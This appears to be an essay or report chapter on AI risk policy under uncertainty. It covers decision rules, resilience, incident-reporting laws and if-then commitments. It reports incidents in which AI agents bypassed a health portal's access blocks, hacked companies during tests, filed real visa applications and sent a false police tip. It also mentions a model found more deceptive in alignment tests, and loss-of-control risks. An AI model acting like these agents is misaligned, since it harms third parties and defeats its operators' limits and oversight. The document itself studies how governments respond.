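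Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not use probabilities. Philosophers sometimes treat it as a formal version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty.

Applied literally, maximin would have the government reject the measure in the example. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the measure and 1,001 with it, because the disaster can still happen and the government has also paid for the measure. If the measure prevented every disaster, the worst outcome with it would be a loss of 1, and under maximin the government would adopt it even at a price of 999. So although maximin is known for its caution, making a disaster less likely does not count in a measure's favour unless the measure rules the disaster out.

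A milder version is to assume the worst credible probability, here 5%, instead of the worst outcome, and then compare average losses. The average loss is 50 without the measure and 36 with it (1 + 5% × 70% × 1,000), so a policymaker using this version would adopt the measure.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot give a precise probability decide as if an unfavourable one were true. Under risk avoidance, they give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities, as homeowners do when they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. If everyone knew that the chance of the disaster was 0.2%, the measure would save only 0.6 on average, but a government that gave disasters double weight would value it at 1.2 and adopt it. Better forecasts would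 remove the case for caution that rests on ambiguity aversion, but not the one that rests on risk avoidance.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006, but only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic. Hopster notes that Henry Shue has a similar "anti-paranoia requirement", which stops people from demanding precautions against any disaster they can imagine.

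AI meets two of these conditions, since reliable probabilities are missing and extinction would be unacceptable. But many people care a great deal about what AI could add to a safe minimum, such as new medicines, so Gardiner's argument does not support a measure that would give up those benefits. It applies more easily to an inexpensive measure that keeps most of them. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which brings probability back into the argument. Anyone who calls an AI takeover realistic has judged that its chance is not negligible, and sceptics dispute that judgement. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project altogether, arguing that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution involves.

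The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. A rule that delays a dangerous AI system might also delay a drug the system would have helped discover. If the precautionary principle forbids every serious risk, it forbids both adopting the rule and not adopting it.

American regulators faced a choice of this kind over bacon in the 1970s. Hansen and Tickner describe the case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. Meat producers used nitrites to prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but scientists found that nitrites could form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. In 1978 the regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after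 monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens. The regulators had found a precaution that reduced one risk without raising the other, although Sunstein is right that a general instruction to avoid risk could not have settled the matter.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making looks for options that do tolerably well across many possible futures. It came out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were separately studying climate change and the transition of Eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies, while their colleague Steven Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could help plan for future wars. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposed that planners ask which actions today are consistent with their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term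 future will bring.

Analysts begin with several strategies and test each one in many simulated futures. They look for the conditions in which a strategy fails, revise it and test it again. Lempert (2015) recommends strategies that change as new information arrives. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which makes sure that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

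The method is meant to avoid preparing only for the most likely future. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza was at the top of the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19.

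A government can compare strategies by their regret, which is how much worse each one does than the best one available in the same future. In the AI example, suppose *p* is between 0.01% and 5% and the measure prevents between 0% and 30% of disasters. If the government adopts the measure, its greatest regret is 1, when the measure prevents nothing. If it does not, its greatest regret is 14, when *p* is 5% and the measure would have prevented 30% of disasters. Adopting the measure is therefore the more robust choice, and the government can decide this without knowing which probability is right. If the measure cost 10 instead of 1, the greatest regret would be 10 with it and 5 without it, so not adopting it would be the more robust choice.

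This approach has a weakness because someone has to choose the futures. If the analysts had left out every probability above 0.5%, the greatest regret without the measure would have been only 0.5, and the answer would have reversed. Sceptics and worriers who disagree about probabilities may just end up disagreeing about which futures are plausible enough to include. Real planners have made lopsided choices. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed what the agency prepared for.

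Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this bias in a pilot study of AI crises. They chose scenarios to be as varied as possible within four types of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. They judged how much various government capabilities would help in each scenario, and ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only if it could stop a crisis decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, and containing a system already in use counted in 32%.

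If a larger study found the same pattern, governments could start preparing before they agreed on a decision rule. But the researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and they did the rating themselves. Some of the agreement also resulted from how the rules were designed, because four of the five required the same minimum score for effectiveness.

### Waiting for better evidence

The calculations so far leave out the government's option to wait and decide later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this option matters when a choice is irreversible, using the example of whether to develop a natural area or preserve it.

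Suppose that developing an area is worth 10, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 8 on average, so development looks better. But if scientists will know the answer next year, the owner can preserve the area for now and develop it only if preservation proves worthless. This plan is worth 13 on average (half of 16 plus half of 10), minus any losses from the delay. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk gains from it, because the owner can use what the scientists learn.

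The same reasoning applies to the AI measure. Suppose the government gives the 5% estimate a 10% chance of being right and the 0.01% estimate a 90% chance. The measure gains 14 if the high estimate is right and loses 0.97 if the low one is, so adopting it now is worth about 0.53 on average (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 0.97). Research will eventually show which estimate is right. If the answer comes before the disaster could happen, the government can wait and adopt the measure only if the high estimate is confirmed, which is worth 1.4 (0.1 × 14). If the answer comes too late, waiting is worth nothing. Waiting is better only if the chance of getting the answer in time is above 0.53 ÷ 1.4, or about 38%.

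This figure assumes that the government cannot recover the cost of an unnecessary measure, and that the measure works just as well if it comes later. Changing either assumption can change the answer completely:

| Assumption | Waiting is better if the chance of timely evidence is above |
|---|---|
| The government can cancel an unnecessary measure and recover 80% of its cost | 75% |
| The government cannot recover the cost | 38% |
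| An unnecessary measure is hard to repeal and ends up costing 1.5 | 5.5% |
| The cost is unrecoverable, and a late measure prevents only 10% of disasters | Waiting is never better |

The last row could describe a rule on open models that comes after developers have published the weights. People will therefore favour waiting if they are thinking of a law that nobody will repeal, but not if they are thinking of a published model that nobody can recall.

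Regulation can be hard to reverse even when the evidence changes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules tend to fix categories in place, which could freeze products and business models before anyone knows which are best. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria, is an example of slow reversal. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after studies reported harm to animals. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe at the usual doses, and American regulators began to allow more uses in the following years, but many consumers still did not want to buy irradiated food.

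Governments can also make timely evidence more likely by paying for research. If the government can't recover the cost of the measure, raising the chance of timely evidence from 20% to 60% makes waiting the better choice and increases the value of its best option from 0.53 to 0.84. Research with that effect would be worth up to 0.31, or nearly a third of the cost of the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge every AI policy partly by its effect on evidence. That effect can favor either open or closed models, because open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed models make it easier for companies to monitor how people use them.

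### False alarms in past regulation

Opponents of precaution often say it leads governments to regulate many risks that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in environmental and health policy and found 88 that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

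Only four cases met this definition: the saccharin warning, the restrictions on irradiated food, the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88 cases and the evidence to be still inconclusive in another third. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, or the critics had considered only part of the risk. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and that failures to act on real dangers are far more common.

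*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of this review. Cox welcomed the idea of checking how often precaution goes wrong, but argued that the reviewers had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. For example, they sometimes treated a statistical association as proof of cause and effect. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgement, and that their definition of a false alarm left out scares that had not led to regulation.

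The complaint about unregulated scares is weak because the review was about mistaken regulation. Cox's objection is more serious. The definition also fails to count rules that go too far against a real but small risk. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, but that damage does not show that every rule against acid rain was proportionate.

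If all the inconclusive cases turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to nearly 40%. Strong evidence of harmlessness is rare. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, for example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Neither 5% nor 40% measures the error rate of precautionary rules, because the 88 cases came from people looking for examples of overreaction. The review is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" are not clearly false, but it cannot show how often a new rule on AI would be unnecessary.

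The swine flu programme is the most useful of the four cases for thinking about AI, because officials had to decide quickly on the basis of a few infections and uncertain theories. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The milder pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Even if vaccination prevented only half of such a loss, the programme would have been worth its planned cost at any chance of a pandemic above about 7%.

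One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, which would have kept the choice open. Other officials thought those signs would come too late to distribute the vaccine in time.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Compensation and legal costs probably came to about another $100 million. Hansen and Tickner consider the decision defensible given what officials knew, although they think dissenting views got too little attention. Storing the vaccine instead would have avoided most of the harm, but might have led to many deaths if the pandemic had arrived as quickly as officials feared.

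### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever its cause. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for a power cut or a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI. Resilience measures can therefore be worthwhile even for people who think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a natural epidemic has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a better detection system would cut that loss by a tenth. The system's expected benefit is 2, so if it costs 1, it is worth having even if AI adds no risk.

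As a result, sceptics and worriers agree on resilience more often than on any other approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligent AI is coming, want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) expects AI systems to approach and exceed human abilities, but it also recommends building resilience and includes loss of control among the dangers that societies should adapt to. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for resilience on the practical grounds that safeguards can fail and thieves could steal a model's weights.

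Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. They call three of them "no regret" policies, which should help whatever happens with AI. These include protecting a free press, building technical expertise in government, and developing early warning systems. The label slightly overstates the case, because a government can still regret a helpful policy if it costs too much or takes money from a better one. But costs are a more familiar subject of political debate than the probability of extinction.

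The agreement ends at the fourth group, which includes encouraging competition, releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would prevent dangerous dependence on a few companies, but acknowledge that the same measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who considers superintelligence likely could reasonably reject this advice, since changing course would not undo the release of an open model.

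Even people who favor resilience may not pay for it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies underinvest in it because everyone benefits, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve. Companies' safety policies focus on prevention and include little about what to do when it fails. Prevention with a 99% chance of stopping each attempt to cause harm would still have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

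Resilience is least useful against threats that leave no time to respond. Mengesha and colleagues judged that most of the capabilities they rated would not be ready in time unless governments prepared them in advance. Governments were better placed to respond to biological attacks and cyberattacks, for which they could use some existing institutions, than to loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the failure of any one could defeat the whole response. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time.

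Other industries developed their emergency procedures over decades by learning from accidents. Mengesha argues that this may not work for AI if failures become more severe and leave less time to react. Nobody could learn from an extinction. For threats like that, Mengesha accepts that prevention is still worth more than resilience. Governments therefore still have to decide how much to spend on preventing something whose probability they do not know.

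## Reporting duties and conditional commitments

Even when evidence is weak, a government has options between a strict rule and no rule. It can require companies to disclose what they know, which should improve the evidence. It can also decide on a strict measure now and apply it only if a particular warning sign appears.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an internal test. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked its requests, so the agent bypassed the blocks and reached non-public files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The email went to a public mailbox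 that staff checked once a day.

The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government had not detected the breach on its own. WSVN's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them, 12 days after the email.

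OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach and another 10 to 40 days to send the email, depending on when in August it found the breach. The company said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have brought the email forward, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach, which the company found only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a review.

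Slow reporting also happens outside AI companies. Australian government agencies take about three months to report data breaches, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026).

### Selective disclosure

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their agents because they keep the records of what the agents did. A victim may notice an intruder without knowing that it was an AI system or whose system it was. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies disclosed other break-ins weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found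 them.

The public record is therefore incomplete and probably unrepresentative. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. It had emailed Services Australia six days earlier, but Tom's Hardware noted that none of the reports seemed to mention the Medicare breach. The omission may be innocent, because OpenAI handles cases that affect outsiders more slowly for security reasons. Even so, anyone who judged its models by those six reports would have missed a more serious case.

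Documenting dangers exposes companies to legal risk, which discourages them from doing it. Casper and colleagues cite a lawsuit against Ford, decided by a California appeals court in 1981, in which internal messages about a danger helped defeat the company. A duty to document dangers would remove the advantage of keeping no records. If outsiders could also compare companies' documents, careful companies would look better than careless ones, giving all of them a reason to improve.

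### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

The fifteen process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend serve four broad purposes:

- **Showing governments what exists:** a public institute that studies AI risks, a register of advanced models, basic information about each model and its intended behaviour, and records of computing power.
- **Finding dangers early:** risk assessments by the developer, assessments by independent outsiders, plans for reducing risks, and documents on security and on procedures for shutting a model down.
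- **Learning from use:** regular reports on how people use a model and with what effects, reports of serious incidents, and labels on AI-generated content.
- **Keeping disclosure honest:** public access to redacted documents and official access to full ones, protection for whistleblowers, and power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors'.

Some of these rules require very little. For example, a developer would have to document whether it had a shutdown procedure, but would not need to have one. Knowing that a developer had none would still be useful to a regulator, and the developer might create one to avoid the embarrassment of admitting it.

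The measures that keep disclosure honest make the other measures more credible. A company could write a flattering assessment of its own model, but an outside assessor or an employee might reveal what it left out.

Casper and colleagues count nine of the fifteen measures that the European Union had fully adopted by February 2025, and five that it had partly adopted. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute. California and New York have since passed laws that include several more.

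### What developers must report

The main American and European reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident as well as in their deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
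| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately |

California's definition of a reportable incident covers harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI break-in so far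 has clearly met it. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference in those cases, because it applies only to incidents that qualify.

Much of what California's developers report stays confidential. They must publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Sidley describes the summaries as confidential, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

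According to IRMI, New York will ask developers only for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A report that brief would alert officials to a problem, but other developers would need much more detail to avoid repeating it.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. GovAI, a research organisation, notes that the EU's rules also do not require an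 independent investigation or make developers share what they learn.

The White House acted after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. Another of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the administration's AI task force as saying notification was "not optional". The task force also demanded openness towards the victims and the public. This was a sharp change from August, when officials had shown industry representatives a framework with no process for public incident reporting and, as Mills reported, had not let them photograph it.

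But the statement named no penalties. No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the task force is not a regulator, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. A company might comply anyway to protect its relations with the government. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not oblige them to notify regulators either. They have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

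Federal agencies have since written a definition that fits the recent cases better. Their voluntary guidance of 16 October defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that the visa applications look like such an incident. The guidance also covers near misses. It excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*), so a company may have to investigate an event before classifying it.

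Binding state laws in the United States therefore do not cover most of the known break-ins, while a voluntary federal definition would include many of them. New York could narrow the gap because the office that administers its law may accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, according to Davis Polk.

### Objections to reporting duties

The objection about burden is strongest for small developers, because only the large ones have already promised to do much of the paperwork. Most current laws exempt small developers, but this leaves a gap in reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available AI models, running on local computers, powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If criminals released such a worm, no large developer would have records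 of it. Allowing victims and independent researchers to file reports would cover some of these cases without requiring every small developer to report.

Reports can also create security risks. An account of how an agent broke into a hospital's computers would help criminals do the same if the hospital had not yet fixed the flaw. This is a good reason to delay publishing the details until the flaw is fixed, but the company could still warn the hospital and the regulator at once. Keeping the details secret permanently would also do harm, because other developers cannot fix a weakness they don't know about.

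Companies also worry that candid reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer notes that the most useful reports set out what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. If a safe harbor for AI companies covered only the report itself, victims could still sue using other evidence.

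The events of October lend some support to the fear that disclosure will lead to wider rules. Anthropic told the government about its models' behaviour, and within hours the White House announced new demands on every AI company. Other companies may have concluded that it is safer to say nothing. But secrecy can provoke regulation too. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, warned that if the public did not trust AI companies, "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On that view, a modest reporting duty would protect companies from stricter rules.

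A broad definition of an incident could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Companies and researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of events in September. Spending two hours on each of 30,000 reports would take 35 people roughly a year. The main federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Delo. Services Australia had trouble with a single email, partly because its mailbox attracted hoaxes.

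A higher threshold would reduce the load, but California's is so high that the break-ins most worth studying have fallen below it. A better rule might require immediate reports of break-ins at outside organisations and a quarterly summary of lesser events. The summary should include the number of test runs, so that officials can compare rates instead of totals.

### If-then commitments

Better reporting gives a government more information to act on, but it does not determine when to act. Holden Karnofsky's essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes if-then commitments as an answer. A developer making such a commitment promises to have certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice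 through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

A commitment to act only if a dangerous ability appears can appeal to people who disagree about how likely that is. Suppose the protective measure would cost $10 billion. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that the ability will appear expects the commitment to cost $200 million on average. Someone who sees a 50% chance expects it to cost $5 billion but wants the protection. Both might accept the commitment, although the sceptic would not agree to spend the $10 billion now. They would still have to agree on which ability matters and what to do if it appears.

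Conditional commitments have had some success. Anthropic was following one when it strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse in 2025. But a trigger is of little use if nobody can measure it, if it is met only after the harm has occurred, or if the company can rewrite it.

### Triggers that are hard to measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

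perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is much easier to measure than danger because developers can calculate it during training, without waiting for a model to attempt something harmful. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that it misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Even if companies measured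 perplexity honestly, it would still be unclear which level is dangerous.

The trigger in Anthropic's own proposal is closer to the danger but harder to measure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company has given members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

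The judge could act before anyone was hurt, unlike a regulator who has to wait for a death. But the judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be, and expert witnesses could offer probabilities as far apart as those in the surveys. The bill would also require regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Their tests would give the judge evidence to rely on besides forecasts.

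### Triggers that come too late

A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six. Between tests the ability can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The company would have to act when a model reached about 35% of the dangerous level, or it could become dangerous before the next test. If the protections took another four months to build, the trigger would have to be at about 18%. A low trigger causes more false alarms. Frequent testing allows a higher one, so it is valuable even when every result is reassuring.

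A compulsory waiting period would apply even if nobody spotted a warning sign. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. His plan for legislation also included outside testing and government power to block risky training. Legislators would still have to define "much stronger".

The recent incidents suggest that a 60-day waiting period might be too short. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company that searched its records no faster could finish the waiting period without knowing what its new model had already done. The waiting period would be more useful if the law also specified what the company had to check before the period ended.

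### Promises that companies can rewrite

A voluntary commitment to pause is weakest once a model has the dangerous ability that calls for the pause. A company can easily promise to pause while that ability is years away, but keeping the promise later could cost billions of dollars and end the company's lead over competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally.

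There is a serious argument for what Anthropic did. If one of three equally dangerous developers stops, the risk falls by a third at most, and by less if its customers and staff move to the other two. The risk could even rise if the most careful developer is the one that stops. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so this is also an argument against having made it. A commitment to pause if competitors did the same would have avoided the problem, but it would have protected nobody unless the competitors agreed.

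OpenAI's decision to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is better evidence that a company can keep to its own standards. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of those standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved the model rather than lower the standards. However, it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and accepting such a short delay is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of a year.

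Writing the trigger into law would stop a company from changing it alone and would bind its competitors too, but companies could still influence it. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The limits Altman and Brockman proposed are meant to change over time, so the companies that agreed on a limit could also agree to raise it.

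Companies need some flexibility to change their triggers, because one that seemed sensible in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A law could allow such changes but require public notice and an outside body's approval, and could apply the old trigger to any model already in training. These rules would let a company correct a flawed test while preventing it from abandoning a sound one because its latest model had failed.

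Triggers can also undermine reporting. If an incident report could lead a judge to halt a model, a company would have a strong reason to search its records less thoroughly. This would be harder to do if outside evaluators had access to those records, or if rules specified which data developers must preserve, as GovAI proposes.
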